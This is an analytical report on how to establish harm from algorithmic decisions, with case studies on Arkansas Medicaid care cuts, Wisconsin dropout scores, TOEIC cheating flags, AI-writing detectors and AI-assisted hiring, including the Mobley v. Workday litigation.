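Almost half of the beneficiaries had their services reduced after the switch, according to the federal appeals ruling in *Elder v. Gillespie* (Smith, 2022). Legal Aid cites the state's own review of May 2016, which put the figure at 47%, or about 4,000 people.

Injuries are documented for far fewer people. Seven beneficiaries sued in a state court in January 2017, alleging that their hours had fallen by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. Midpage's summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's 2017 ruling lists the harms as going without food, staying in soiled clothing, missing treatments, isolation, a greater risk of falling and worsening medical conditions. The court agreed that the plaintiffs had shown irreparable harm and upheld a temporary order protecting them. The ruling is stronger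 evidence than an allegation, but it concerned temporary protection, so it was not a final finding about the cause of each injury. It also did not cover the other people who had lost hours.

The rulings give much less support to the claim that the algorithm made errors. A federal court held in 2016 that the notices people received did not properly explain their cuts. In May 2018 a state judge barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it adopted the method with proper public notice. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* reported that the published notice had not mentioned the new method and that a letter had promised people "the same services". The state brought the algorithm back within days through an emergency rule, and the judge held the state in contempt.

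The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019) because the order had barred only improper adoption of a rule. Chief Justice Kemp dissented, calling the state's disobedience deliberate. By then, a final rule had replaced the emergency one and the ban had ended. One of the beneficiaries' lawyers writes in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that a court threw the algorithm out. That was the result in 2018, but the court based its decision on the lack of notice, not on the accuracy of the calculations.

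Hoffmann reports that court scrutiny revealed faults in how the system handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. These faults caused wrong calculations for more than 19% of beneficiaries, and neither the state nor the vendor had found them despite continuing complaints. Legal Aid reports that in the federal trial, the state's software and the founder of the RUGs system produced different results for the same client. This comparison is a good test of the software because the client and the rules were the same in both calculations.

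Even so, the errors cannot explain most of the cuts. If about 19% of people had wrong calculations and every error reduced their hours, errors would account for only about two fifths of the 47% who lost hours. The others lost care because of the method and the hours the state had assigned to each group.

#### Separating the error from the policy

Suppose a nurse used to allot a woman with cerebral palsy 56 hours of home care a week. The faulty software allots her 32, and the same algorithm with correct code would have allotted her 40. She has lost 24 hours compared with the old procedure, but the coding error accounts for only eight of them. The other 16 come from the decision to adopt this algorithm and the hours it assigns, so correcting the code would not restore them.

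The state objected to using the old procedure as a baseline. It argued that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism and that the algorithm was more objective, while recipients replied that nobody had shown such bias, according to IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. The state also said that a substantial share of people had gained hours, which would matter for judging the programme as a whole. But Legal Aid says the state provided no data on the size of the gains or losses, and admitted losing the data behind the hours for each group. Without those data, it is hard to defend the new hours as more accurate than the old ones. Hoffmann notes that many people's needs had not changed since their previous assessment, which supports attributing their cuts to the new method.

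The second link is direct for someone who cannot get out of bed or turn over by herself. If no aide comes, she may miss a meal or develop a sore. For other people, whether losing hours leads to injury depends on who else can help. A daughter might cover the lost hours and prevent the injury, but she may have to give up paid work and so be harmed instead. Legal Aid advised families to keep a log of the extra help they gave and what they still could not do. Such a log would be some of the best evidence on this link because it records what happened while the hours were missing.

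| Entry | Arkansas |
|---|---|
| Output | one of 23 groups, with fixed weekly hours |
| Action | state cuts the hours, with no power for the nurse to adjust them |
| Harm | lost care; for the seven plaintiffs, hunger, soiled clothing, missed treatment and worsening conditions |
| Baseline | the nurse's last allocation, or the same algorithm without errors |
| Evidence | old and new hours, the nurse's answers, a recalculation, care logs, court records |
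| Weakest link | how much of one person's cut came from an error; what injuries people outside the lawsuit suffered |

#### What the state should have asked

In 2015 the state had two years of answers to the same questionnaire and the hours its nurses had chosen. It could have run the algorithm on those answers and listed everyone who would lose, say, a fifth of their hours. Nurses could then have visited a sample of them to see what care they would miss. An independent recalculation for people with each major condition might have caught the algorithm's problems with diabetes and cerebral palsy before anyone lost care.

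The state also needed to ask who could correct a wrong result. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who helped develop such systems, said in an article reproduced by IHPI that he recommends phasing in changes and leaving people some room to adjust the results. He said Arkansas did not take that advice. According to Legal Aid, senior officials testified that they could not explain the algorithm. A person who appealed might therefore find nobody able to say why her hours had fallen.

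Appeals should at least have delayed the harm, because Medicaid rules require a state to continue services until the hearing if someone appeals in time. But under the questionnaire and algorithm that replaced RUGs in 2019, three people lost care before their hearings, for about two or three months. According to *Elder v. Gillespie*, the state conceded this and called it a mistake. The plaintiffs alleged that at least 30 beneficiaries had appealed in time and still lost services until a lawyer intervened. Before relying on appeals as a safeguard, the state should have filed a test appeal and checked whether its computers stopped the cut.

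## Education: dropout predictions and cheating flags

In Wisconsin, software predicted fairly well which students would not finish high school on time, but it is unclear whether the predictions changed anything for those students. In the United Kingdom, a student flagged for cheating on an English test could lose her visa, and the main uncertainty is whether the flag was correct.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

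From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) gave each middle-school student a score from 0 to 100 that estimated their chance of finishing high school within four years of starting it. The system used more than 40 facts about the student and their school, including attendance, test results, suspensions, race and family income.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* gives the statewide threshold as 78.5. The margin of error was usually about three points, so a student who scored below 75.5 was "high risk", above 81.5 "low risk", and in between "moderate risk". School staff had to log on to see the labels. The department advised them to start with high-risk students, but staff could choose tutoring, counselling or no intervention.

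Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the labels with what happened to about 215,000 eighth-graders. Their rates imply roughly the following for every 1,000 students:

| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not graduate on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | just under 70% | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 83% | 10 |
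| Low risk | 830 | nearly 97% | 25 |

The labels clearly separate the groups. But the low-risk group is so large that it included more than a third of the students who did not graduate on time. The lack of a warning could have harmed these students, though only at a school that would have acted on one.

The scores also ranked some students unfairly. White students with scores of about 35 graduated at the same rate, roughly 80%, as non-White students with scores of about 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have reached these White students before the non-White students, although both groups were equally likely to drop out. Help from schools is unlikely to explain the 45-point gap between the White students' scores and their graduation rate, because the gap is far larger than any effect the study found plausible.

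#### Did the label change anything?

To estimate the label's effect, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below each risk threshold. They included only districts that logged on at least once a year. Among 1,888 students within a point of the high-risk threshold, a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimated increase from a moderate label instead of a low one was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

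An effect of 4.8 points would be impressive, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. If it held for every high-risk student, about 340 more students in each year group would graduate. But the data are also compatible with no effect, or with a small harm, which could happen if teachers expected less of students labeled high-risk. The study therefore doesn't show that DEWS failed, only that nearly a decade of accurate predictions was not enough to establish a benefit.

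One possible reason is that the first link was weak. Perdomo and colleagues conjecture that schools lacked the guidance and resources to turn a label into useful help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores.

Without those records, the two links can't be separated. Suppose the high-risk label raises the share of students who get tutoring from 30% to 40%, and tutoring raises a student's chance of graduating by ten percentage points. The label then adds one point to the graduation rate. It would also add one point if it led every labelled student to get tutoring, but tutoring raised the chance of graduating by only one point. In the first case the state should get more schools to act, and in the second it should look for better tutoring.

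The threshold comparison can also miss benefits. Schools could see the score itself and set their own threshold. If a principal offered help to everyone below 85, students on both sides of the state's high-risk line would get it, and graduation rates would not jump at that line even if the help worked well. The study estimates the effect of changing a student's label, which is narrower than the effect of DEWS compared with having no system.

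#### A list of schools instead of a list of students

Perdomo and colleagues also compared a model trained on facts about students and their surroundings with one trained only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. Among the 11% of students each model ranked most at risk, the on-time graduation rate was 61% for the group chosen with individual data and 68% for the group chosen without it.

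They argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. If help adds five percentage points to a student's chance of graduating, it is wasted only on students who are almost certain to graduate anyway, and neither group has many such students. Helping either group would therefore produce about the same number of extra graduates.

This assumes that the help works equally well for everyone who isn't already likely to graduate. It might not, but the error could go either way, because the students chosen by school had better marks and attendance and may have been easier to help. Choosing by school also overlooks struggling students at good schools, but it allows remedies that no individual score can trigger, such as smaller classes. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five of the state's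 more than 500 high schools produce 10% of its dropouts.

The case depends on how segregated Wisconsin's schools are, and the study warns against applying it to a place like New York City. But before buying individual predictions, any school system could usefully ask how much they would add to a list of the schools that need help.

In October 2023 the state took the scores offline. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called this a pause to explore tools that meet schools' current needs.

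#### Evidence from other systems

Montana's system is a better test of whether use matters, because schools had to upload data each time they wanted new scores. *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) found no significant link between adopting the system and graduation, but students in schools that uploaded data several times a year were 0.8 percentage points more likely to graduate. In a survey, 39% of participating schools reported using no data when deciding how to help students.

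This fits a weak first link but is far from proof. Only about 35 people answered the survey, and schools that keep uploading data may be better organised in other ways. Clausen and colleagues, one of whom works for the state agency that built the system, say the result is not causal. They also found that students with a score were three percentage points more likely to graduate than similar students without one. But some of the students without a score had changed schools after the upload, and changing schools is itself a sign of risk.

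The second link may be weak too. *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment* (Dee, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an established support programme with 2,528 students in two disadvantaged urban districts. The overall effect on graduation was small and statistically insignificant, though results varied by site and over time. If an established programme does little to raise graduation rates, persuading more schools to act on a label may not achieve much either.

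A German university emailed warnings directly to at-risk students, which removed the school as an intermediate step in the causal chain. *Keeping an Eye on Students* reports no significant average effect. Some previously active students responded by registering for fewer exams and got slightly better grades, while inactive students did not respond. In structured programmes, the probability of dropping out rose slightly.

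The most informative design is a trial of 4,000 schools in Guatemala, described in the World Bank's *Guatemala* (2025). One group of schools gets training and a manual on keeping students in school, a second also gets lists of high-risk students, and a third gets reminders as well. A control group gets nothing. Comparing the first two groups will isolate the effect of the lists. The Wisconsin data could not do this for schools that would have helped their students anyway.

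### The TOEIC English test

In February 2014, the BBC programme *Panorama* filmed organised cheating at British centres for the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), which many foreign students took to get a visa. Stand-ins sat the speaking tests, and invigilators read out answers to the multiple-choice questions. ETS, the company behind the test, then searched its recordings for voices that appeared under more than one name.

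Hoffmann's account gives 97% as the share of recordings that the software flagged. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) shows that this figure describes a later stage:

| Stage | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All tests, UK and overseas | 66,471 | – |
| Flagged by the software | 58,464 | 88% of all tests |
| Flag upheld by human listeners | 33,735 | 58% of flags |
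| UK tests finally "invalid" | 33,663 | 58% of UK tests |
| UK tests finally "questionable" | 22,476 | 39% of UK tests |
| UK tests cleared | 2,222 | 4% of UK tests |

The 97% combines the invalid and questionable results in the UK after people had reviewed the flags, so it is neither the share of proven cheats nor the software's flagging rate.

At the first link, two listeners checked each flag separately and doubted 42% of them, so they did not simply accept the software's output. But their doubts rarely cleared anyone. Most of the doubtful cases presumably became "questionable", a label ETS also used when a test centre had many invalid results. Students with a questionable result kept their visas, but had to take a new test and attend an interview to extend them.

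#### Seven decisions, but few checks

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, cancelled the visas of people with invalid results and did not let them retake the test. Counting the two listeners separately, about seven human decisions came between a flag and a forced removal, and some students also had an appeal:

| Decision | What it rested on | New evidence about this student? |
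|---|---|---|
| Two listeners each uphold the flag | the recordings | yes, on whether the voices match |
| ETS reviews results by test centre | the pattern at the centre | no, only about the centre |
| Home Office accepts ETS's list | assurances from ETS, exam marks, other intelligence | no, only about cheating in general |
| Officials match the name to a person | immigration records | only on identity |
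| Home Office cancels the visa | the invalid result | no |
| Officers remove the student | the cancelled visa | no |
| Tribunal hears an appeal | the student's testimony and the other evidence | yes |

Only the listeners checked the voices before the visa was cancelled. Five civil servants visited ETS in 2014 and heard some recordings, but none had expertise in voice recognition. The Home Office could not inspect ETS's individual assessments and did not seek an expert opinion for two years. The later decisions therefore added little protection against a wrong flag.

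The listeners used the same files as the software, so a mislabelled file could mislead both. Suppose a test centre saved a stand-in's recording under the name of a student who had taken her own test. The software would correctly match the voice to other recordings, and both listeners would correctly agree, even though the student was innocent. Some students who obtained their recordings heard somebody else's voice, which could mean either that they had used a stand-in or that ETS had the wrong file. The files lacked the original time, date and location stamps that might have settled the question.

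Estimates of the number of wrong flags depend heavily on assumptions. An expert for the National Union of Students suggested that up to 2,000 people might have been wrongly accused, given error rates of up to 20% for the software and 30% for the listeners. Multiplying those rates gives 6%, or about 2,000 of the invalid UK tests. This calculation assumes that the two error rates are independent, which they would not be if poor recordings misled both the software and the listeners.

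The Home Office's expert put the share of wrong accusations well below 1%. He started from a 2% error rate in a pilot with another ETS test and argued that the listeners would have removed most of those errors. The listeners doubted 42% of the flags, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate unless thousands of the flags they doubted were correct. That is possible, since ETS told them to reject any doubtful match. But neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how accurate the listeners were.

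There is good evidence of large-scale cheating. By April 2019, courts had convicted 25 people of organising it, and 92% of the invalid speaking tests had scores typical of fluent speakers. Yet 100 of the invalid tests had scores below the level required for study, which is odd if a fluent stand-in took them. The National Audit Office found no evidence that the Home Office had looked into such anomalies. It concluded that widespread cheating was likely but that nobody could say accurately how many innocent people had been affected by the response.

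#### What students lost

For a student with an invalid result, the links in the causal chain are fairly strong. The Home Office's policy tied the result to the visa, and without a visa she could not finish her course in Britain. By March 2019, at least 11,356 people with an invalid or questionable result had left the country, 2,468 of them by force. Not all of these departures were harms from wrong flags, because many people had probably cheated and some left for other reasons.

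A rival causal chain could explain why some students lost their places. In 2014 the Home Office revoked the licences of 75 colleges and a university to sponsor foreign students, and their students had to find new courses whether or not they had taken TOEIC. A student who lost her place this way might have lost it even if ETS had cleared her own test. The flags may still have contributed, since the Home Office used ETS's results to decide which colleges to investigate. If so, she was harmed by flags on other people's tests, and the records of her own test would not show it.

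Appeals offer some evidence about whether individual students cheated, but it is limited. People with flagged tests won 40% of the first-level appeals that tribunals decided. The Home Office analysed 385 of its early defeats and found that the student had shown they took the test legitimately in 17% of cases, and that cheating was not proven in another 57%. Later successful appeals are less informative. Of 18 in May 2018, 15 involved an appellant with a British child or spouse, so the tribunal could let the appellant stay without deciding that they were innocent.

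Many students also struggled to reach a tribunal. Some could appeal only after leaving Britain, until the courts ruled in December 2017 that this did not adequately protect their rights. The charity Migrant Voice knew of students who had spent more than £40,000 on their cases. Even students who won could lose years of study while they waited.

### AI-writing detectors

Software that estimates whether an AI model wrote an essay creates a similar chain, from a flag to a teacher's accusation to a failed course. A foreign student who is expelled could also lose her visa. ETS's listeners could compare two voices, but a score of "90% AI" gives the teacher no second text to compare with the essay. A second detector may not help, because both may wrongly flag the same plain, predictable prose.

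How often a flag is wrong also depends on how many students cheat. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 10,000 essays, it would give these results:

| AI-written essays | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 55% |

The detector has the same error rate in both rows. Most of its flags would be right at a TOEIC centre where nearly everybody used a stand-in, but that rate could be unacceptable in a class where few people cheat.

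Drafts, notes and a document's edit history are better evidence than the score, because they can show how this student wrote this essay. Talking with the student about the essay can help too, although a student who understands her topic may still have used AI to write about it. An investigator can test the first link by asking whether the teacher had doubts before seeing the score. A teacher who had already noticed invented references might have accused the student anyway.

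### Why educational harm is hard to measure

An eighth-grader received her DEWS label almost five years before she was due to graduate. In that time she might change schools, fall ill or get a new teacher who made more difference than any programme. The Kenyan clinics testing AI Consult could phone patients after two weeks, but in Wisconsin, researchers who had scores from 2013 onwards could follow only four year groups to graduation by 2021.

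These other causes don't necessarily bias a threshold comparison, but they make its result noisier. Halving the width of the Wisconsin confidence interval would take about four times as many students near the threshold, or 16 cohorts instead of four. Researchers could also include students further from the threshold, but those students are less alike.

The system also changes during the wait for graduation outcomes. The model that scored eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from students who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016. The pandemic cancelled the 2020 state exams, so the department reused test results from the year before. A finding about students who graduated in 2021 may be weak evidence about the labels schools see today.

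Schools can measure outcomes such as attendance sooner than graduation, but these may not predict who graduates. Perdomo and colleagues cite a randomised trial of an early-warning system in 73 Midwestern schools. After a year, slightly fewer students were chronically absent, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grades. Better attendance might eventually lead to more graduations, or it might be the system's only effect.

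Lost visas are easier to date, but the later losses are just as uncertain. A student removed in 2014 may have lost a degree and the higher pay it would have brought, if she would otherwise have finished her course. Comparing students like her with those whose results were only questionable would not show what she lost, because the two groups probably differed in how many had cheated and how good their English was.

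Schools can at least start collecting evidence for the first link straight away. For each label, they could record who saw it, what help the student was already getting, what staff offered next and whether the student accepted it. Within a term, schools could see whether the labels were changing what staff did. If they weren't, schools would know the system wasn't working without waiting five years for graduation figures.

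## Hiring: ranked and screened applicants

The chain starts when the AI system scores, ranks or automatically rejects an applicant. A recruiter may then open the application and invite the applicant to an interview, and a hiring manager decides whether to make an offer. An applicant who gets no offer loses earnings, but how much depends on what other work she finds, and employers rarely learn what happened to the people they rejected.

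Most applicants drop out at one of these steps for ordinary reasons. A low ranking keeps an applicant from getting a job only if she would otherwise have passed all the later steps, so the harm is often the loss of a chance at the job, not of the job itself.

### Rankings and filters

A recruiter can overrule a ranking by opening an application near the bottom, but a filter removes applications before anyone sees them, as in the European Commission's recruitment example. With a filter, the employer acts earlier, by switching it on and setting its threshold. The first link in the causal chain is then almost automatic, as it was for the home-care hours in Arkansas.

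| Entry | Ranked low | Filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Output | low score or position | automatic rejection |
| Human action | recruiter passes over the application or never opens it | employer sets the threshold in advance |
| Harm | lost chance of an interview, and possibly a job and earnings | same |
| Baseline | same application with an unbiased ranking, or the earlier procedure | same application with an unbiased filter, or the earlier procedure |
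| Evidence | log of which files the recruiter opened, and in what order | score, threshold and time of rejection |
| Weakest link | whether a higher position would have led to an interview and a job | whether she would have got the job after passing the filter |

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. That suggests rankings are more common than filters, but a ranking can become a filter when there are many applications. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, describe a vacancy for a junior software engineer that attracted 34,493 applications. Reading each for one minute would take a recruiter more than 14 working weeks. If she stops after the first 300, the ranking has filtered out everyone else, even though she was free to keep reading.

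### People who followed biased recommendations

Wilson and colleagues tested how much a biased recommendation changes whom people choose to interview. They recruited 528 people online in the United States. In each task, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similarly strong work histories. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and membership of student and ethnic societies signalled race.

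The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its bias. "Moderate" recommendations favoured White candidates about as often as three real language models did, or reversed that preference. "Severe" ones recommended candidates of only one race. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates, based on 1,526 tasks:

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
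|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted the severe bias slightly, but still sided with the AI in 85% to 91% of cases. People who thought the recommendations were poor also changed their choices, at least under some conditions.

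Because the researchers randomised the recommendations, this is good evidence that biased advice can change decisions. But the task made the advice unusually easy to follow. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, and anyone choosing three people had to favour one race, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a noticeably weaker candidate. The experiment doesn't show that a recruiter would pass over a clearly better one. Participants also chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original tasks, so some people were probably not reading carefully. The researchers excluded those tasks.

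The University of Washington (2025) reported that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. This possible remedy needs more testing, because the paper describes the drop as a trend and none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

### Why a biased score need not mean biased hiring

The moderate bias came from a method that two of the researchers had used in 2024, when they had language models rank résumés. According to the University of Washington, the models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11%. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses the data, which it puts at about nine million data points. That is enough to estimate the models' preferences precisely, but the data cover only the models' output.

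Newer models can have the opposite preference. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six "decision models", language models built to give answers that other software acts on. The test covered 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, and changed only the person's gender, age or race. Five models gave women a significantly higher probability of a favourable answer than men. Yet changing a man to a woman altered only 34 to 110 of 3,150 final answers, or about 1% to 3.5%, because both probabilities usually fell on the same side of the decision threshold.

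A small preference can also have a large effect. Havinga asked one model to guess which child had written a phrase that gave no clue to gender. The model gave "girl" an average probability of 59%, but "girl" was its top answer in 89% of the cases where it chose a girl or a boy. Something similar could happen in hiring. Suppose software scores every applicant at 71 but takes two points off one group. This bias makes no difference to who gets an interview if the employer interviews everyone above 50, but it excludes the whole group if the employer interviews only those above 70.

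A result from one test may not carry over to another task or model. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) scored models from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less bias. A small Llama model scored 0.87 in education but 0.22 in recruitment. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored résumés lower when they included a name, and others scored them higher. Changing names can also miss biases, such as the preference reported in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), which depends on which chatbot the applicant used.

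Recruiters can also weaken or strengthen the bias, and they have biases of their own. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a field study by Pisanelli in which automated screening reduced the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two thirds, compared with recruiters reading the CVs. A system can therefore be biased compared with a neutral ranking but fairer than the procedure it replaces.

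### Field experiments on real vacancies

Aka and colleagues ran two experiments on real vacancies with micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and reports on their skills. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1.

In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical positions completed the interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant either to a recruiter who saw the résumé and the AI's report or to one who saw the résumé but not the report. Hiring managers then interviewed everyone on both shortlists without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others, a difference of 17.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 34).

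The second experiment made the AI interview part of the application process for the junior engineering job. The difference was 20 points, but the interval runs from about −3 to 43, so chance could explain it.

The first experiment is fairly good evidence that the report changed decisions and helped recruiters find people whom the hiring managers wanted. Some applicants also gained, because recruiters with the report chose people with weaker résumé scores who showed stronger skills in the AI interview. However, the pass rate among shortlisted people doesn't show how many good applicants the recruiters turned away. The study also didn't measure how well the people hired did the job.

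About 75% of the applicants invited to an AI interview did not complete it. Their own decision to drop out was the human action between the system and the lost chance. Aka and colleagues cite a randomised study by Avery and others in which requiring an AI-evaluated interview reduced the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, with the largest effects among women and the most qualified. An audit that examined only completed interviews would miss applicants who dropped out because of this requirement.

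### A group loses jobs, but nobody can show that one was hers

In this invented example, an employer has 20 posts and 1,000 equally qualified applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. Software recommends 100 people for interview, 70 from group A (14% of that group) and 30 from group B (6%). The recruiter follows the recommendations for 75 of the 100 interview places and fills the other 25 without regard to the software or the applicants' group. Everyone interviewed has a one-in-five chance of a job.

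| Average result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 70 | 30 |
| Interviews that follow the software | 52.5 | 22.5 |
| Other interviews | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Jobs | 13 | 7 |
| Jobs with a neutral ranking | 10 | 10 |

Group B loses three jobs on average. More generally:

jobs lost = posts × share of interviews that follow the software × (group's fair share − its share of recommendations)

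Here that is 20 × 0.75 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 3. Group B would lose four jobs if the recruiter always followed the software, as with a filter, and two if she followed it half the time. If each lost job costs someone £12,000 in pay before they find similar work, group B loses £36,000. Group A gains the three jobs, so the employer still makes 20 good hires and may never notice a problem.

In group B, 493 applicants were rejected, and 490 would have been rejected under a neutral ranking. If the seven who were hired would also have been hired under a neutral ranking, exactly three of the 493 lost a job to the bias, so the probability that the bias caused a given applicant's rejection is about 0.6%. If none of the seven would have been hired, ten of the 493 lost a job to the bias, and the probability is about 2%. Both figures are far below the "more likely than not" standard for the probability of causation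 in a single case.

Repeating the process doesn't help her. Over 100 similar rounds, group B would get about 700 of 2,000 posts instead of 1,000. Chance could not plausibly explain that, so the harm to the group would be practically certain. But group B would have 49,300 rejected applicants, and the probability for each would still be 0.6%.

Better records could help some applicants. Suppose a woman reruns her application with only her group changed, and the software now recommends her. This shows that bias kept her from being recommended. The recruiter interviews about three quarters of the people recommended, so bias probably kept her from getting an interview too. But only one interviewee in five gets a job, so she still can't show that she would probably have been hired.

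The example also suggests looking for bias at the interview stage. In a single round, a neutral process would give group B seven or fewer of the 20 posts about 13% of the time, so the hires alone are weak evidence of bias. It would give the group 35 or fewer of the 100 interviews only about once in 1,000 rounds.

### Finding out about people who were rejected

An employer can see how its recruits perform, but not how the applicants it rejected would have performed. If the software wrongly rejects good applicants, the performance data won't include them. Retraining the software on successful recruits can then repeat the mistake, much as the ECMO model learned from patients whom doctors had not treated.

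**Audits** compare groups' pass rates at each stage. They can cover every applicant, but they require data on who belongs to which group. A gap doesn't prove bias if the groups differ in qualifications, a possibility the invented example ruled out by assumption.

**Paired applications** solve that problem. Researchers send employers near-identical résumés with different names. In the best-known study, from 2004, résumés with White-associated names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-associated names. The method tests the software and the recruiter together. Running the same pairs through the software alone shows how much of the difference was already in its output. But fictional applicants can't take a job, so the method normally stops at the callback.

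**Randomised ranking** can test later steps with real people. An employer could move some applications up or down the list at random. If recruiters invited 10% of the applicants placed on the first page and 2% of similar applicants placed on the tenth, the difference would be the effect of position. The employer could also reserve a few interview places for randomly chosen applicants whom the software had ranked low, without telling the interviewers which applicants these were. If they passed as often as the others, a high rank would not indicate a better candidate. The employer would need to combine results from many vacancies, because a few interviews would prove little.

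Researchers can also track rejected applicants. Aka and colleagues checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles after five months. Among applicants asked to do the AI interview, 41% of those shortlisted reported a new job, compared with 23% of those who passed the interview, 21% of those who failed it and 16% of those who never completed it. Shortlisting may not have caused the higher rate, because recruiters chose people who may have been more likely to find work anyway. Profiles also leave out pay, and some people don't update them. Even so, this is more than most employers know about the people they reject. Aylin Caliskan, who worked on the University of Washington experiment, said privacy concerns make access to real hiring data "almost impossible".

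### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software employers use to collect and process job applications. He alleges that its AI discriminates by race, age and disability. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. Four other people over 40 say they submitted hundreds of applications and were nearly always rejected. Each reports at least one automated rejection email for a job they were qualified for. Such an email doesn't establish that a filter made the decision, since software can also send out a recruiter's rejection.

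On 16 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which let other applicants aged 40 or over join (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*). This is a disparate impact claim, so the plaintiffs must identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disadvantage to older applicants. They don't have to show that anyone meant to discriminate.

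Workday argued that it does not recommend or screen out applicants, and that employers choose whether to use its AI features. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job posting and gives the employer a result such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The court held that the claim covers more than automatic rejection, because software can contribute to a decision by recommending some applicants over others. It defined the collective to include people whom the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if the employer received that result or Workday automatically rejected them. The definition excludes people screened only by criteria that the employer chose and could have applied with a spreadsheet.

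The order also deals with the problem of the 493 rejected applicants. To seek a change in Workday's practices, applicants need only show that they were denied the chance to compete on equal terms and intend to apply through the platform again. They don't have to show that they would have got a job. In claims for damages, an applicant's qualifications may matter, and the court said it could deal with those individually later.

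In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored or ranked the overwhelming majority of the people who joined.

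If Workday is right about that, the causal chain for those people contains no AI output, and their claims would fail before anyone examined what recruiters did. Employers' logs could help settle the point, where they survive.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison with a "no AI" baseline is weak. In the invented example, the biased ranking raised group B's rejection rate only from 98.0% to 98.6%, although the group lost three of its ten expected jobs. Lists of rejections from applicants who are nearly always rejected could not reveal a difference that small. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants got interviews before and after each employer enabled the feature.

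That test needs applicants' ages. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include ages, and the plaintiffs' expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation. In its 2025 order, the court had suggested graduation years as a substitute. The court has not decided whether the software put older applicants at a disadvantage, and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.
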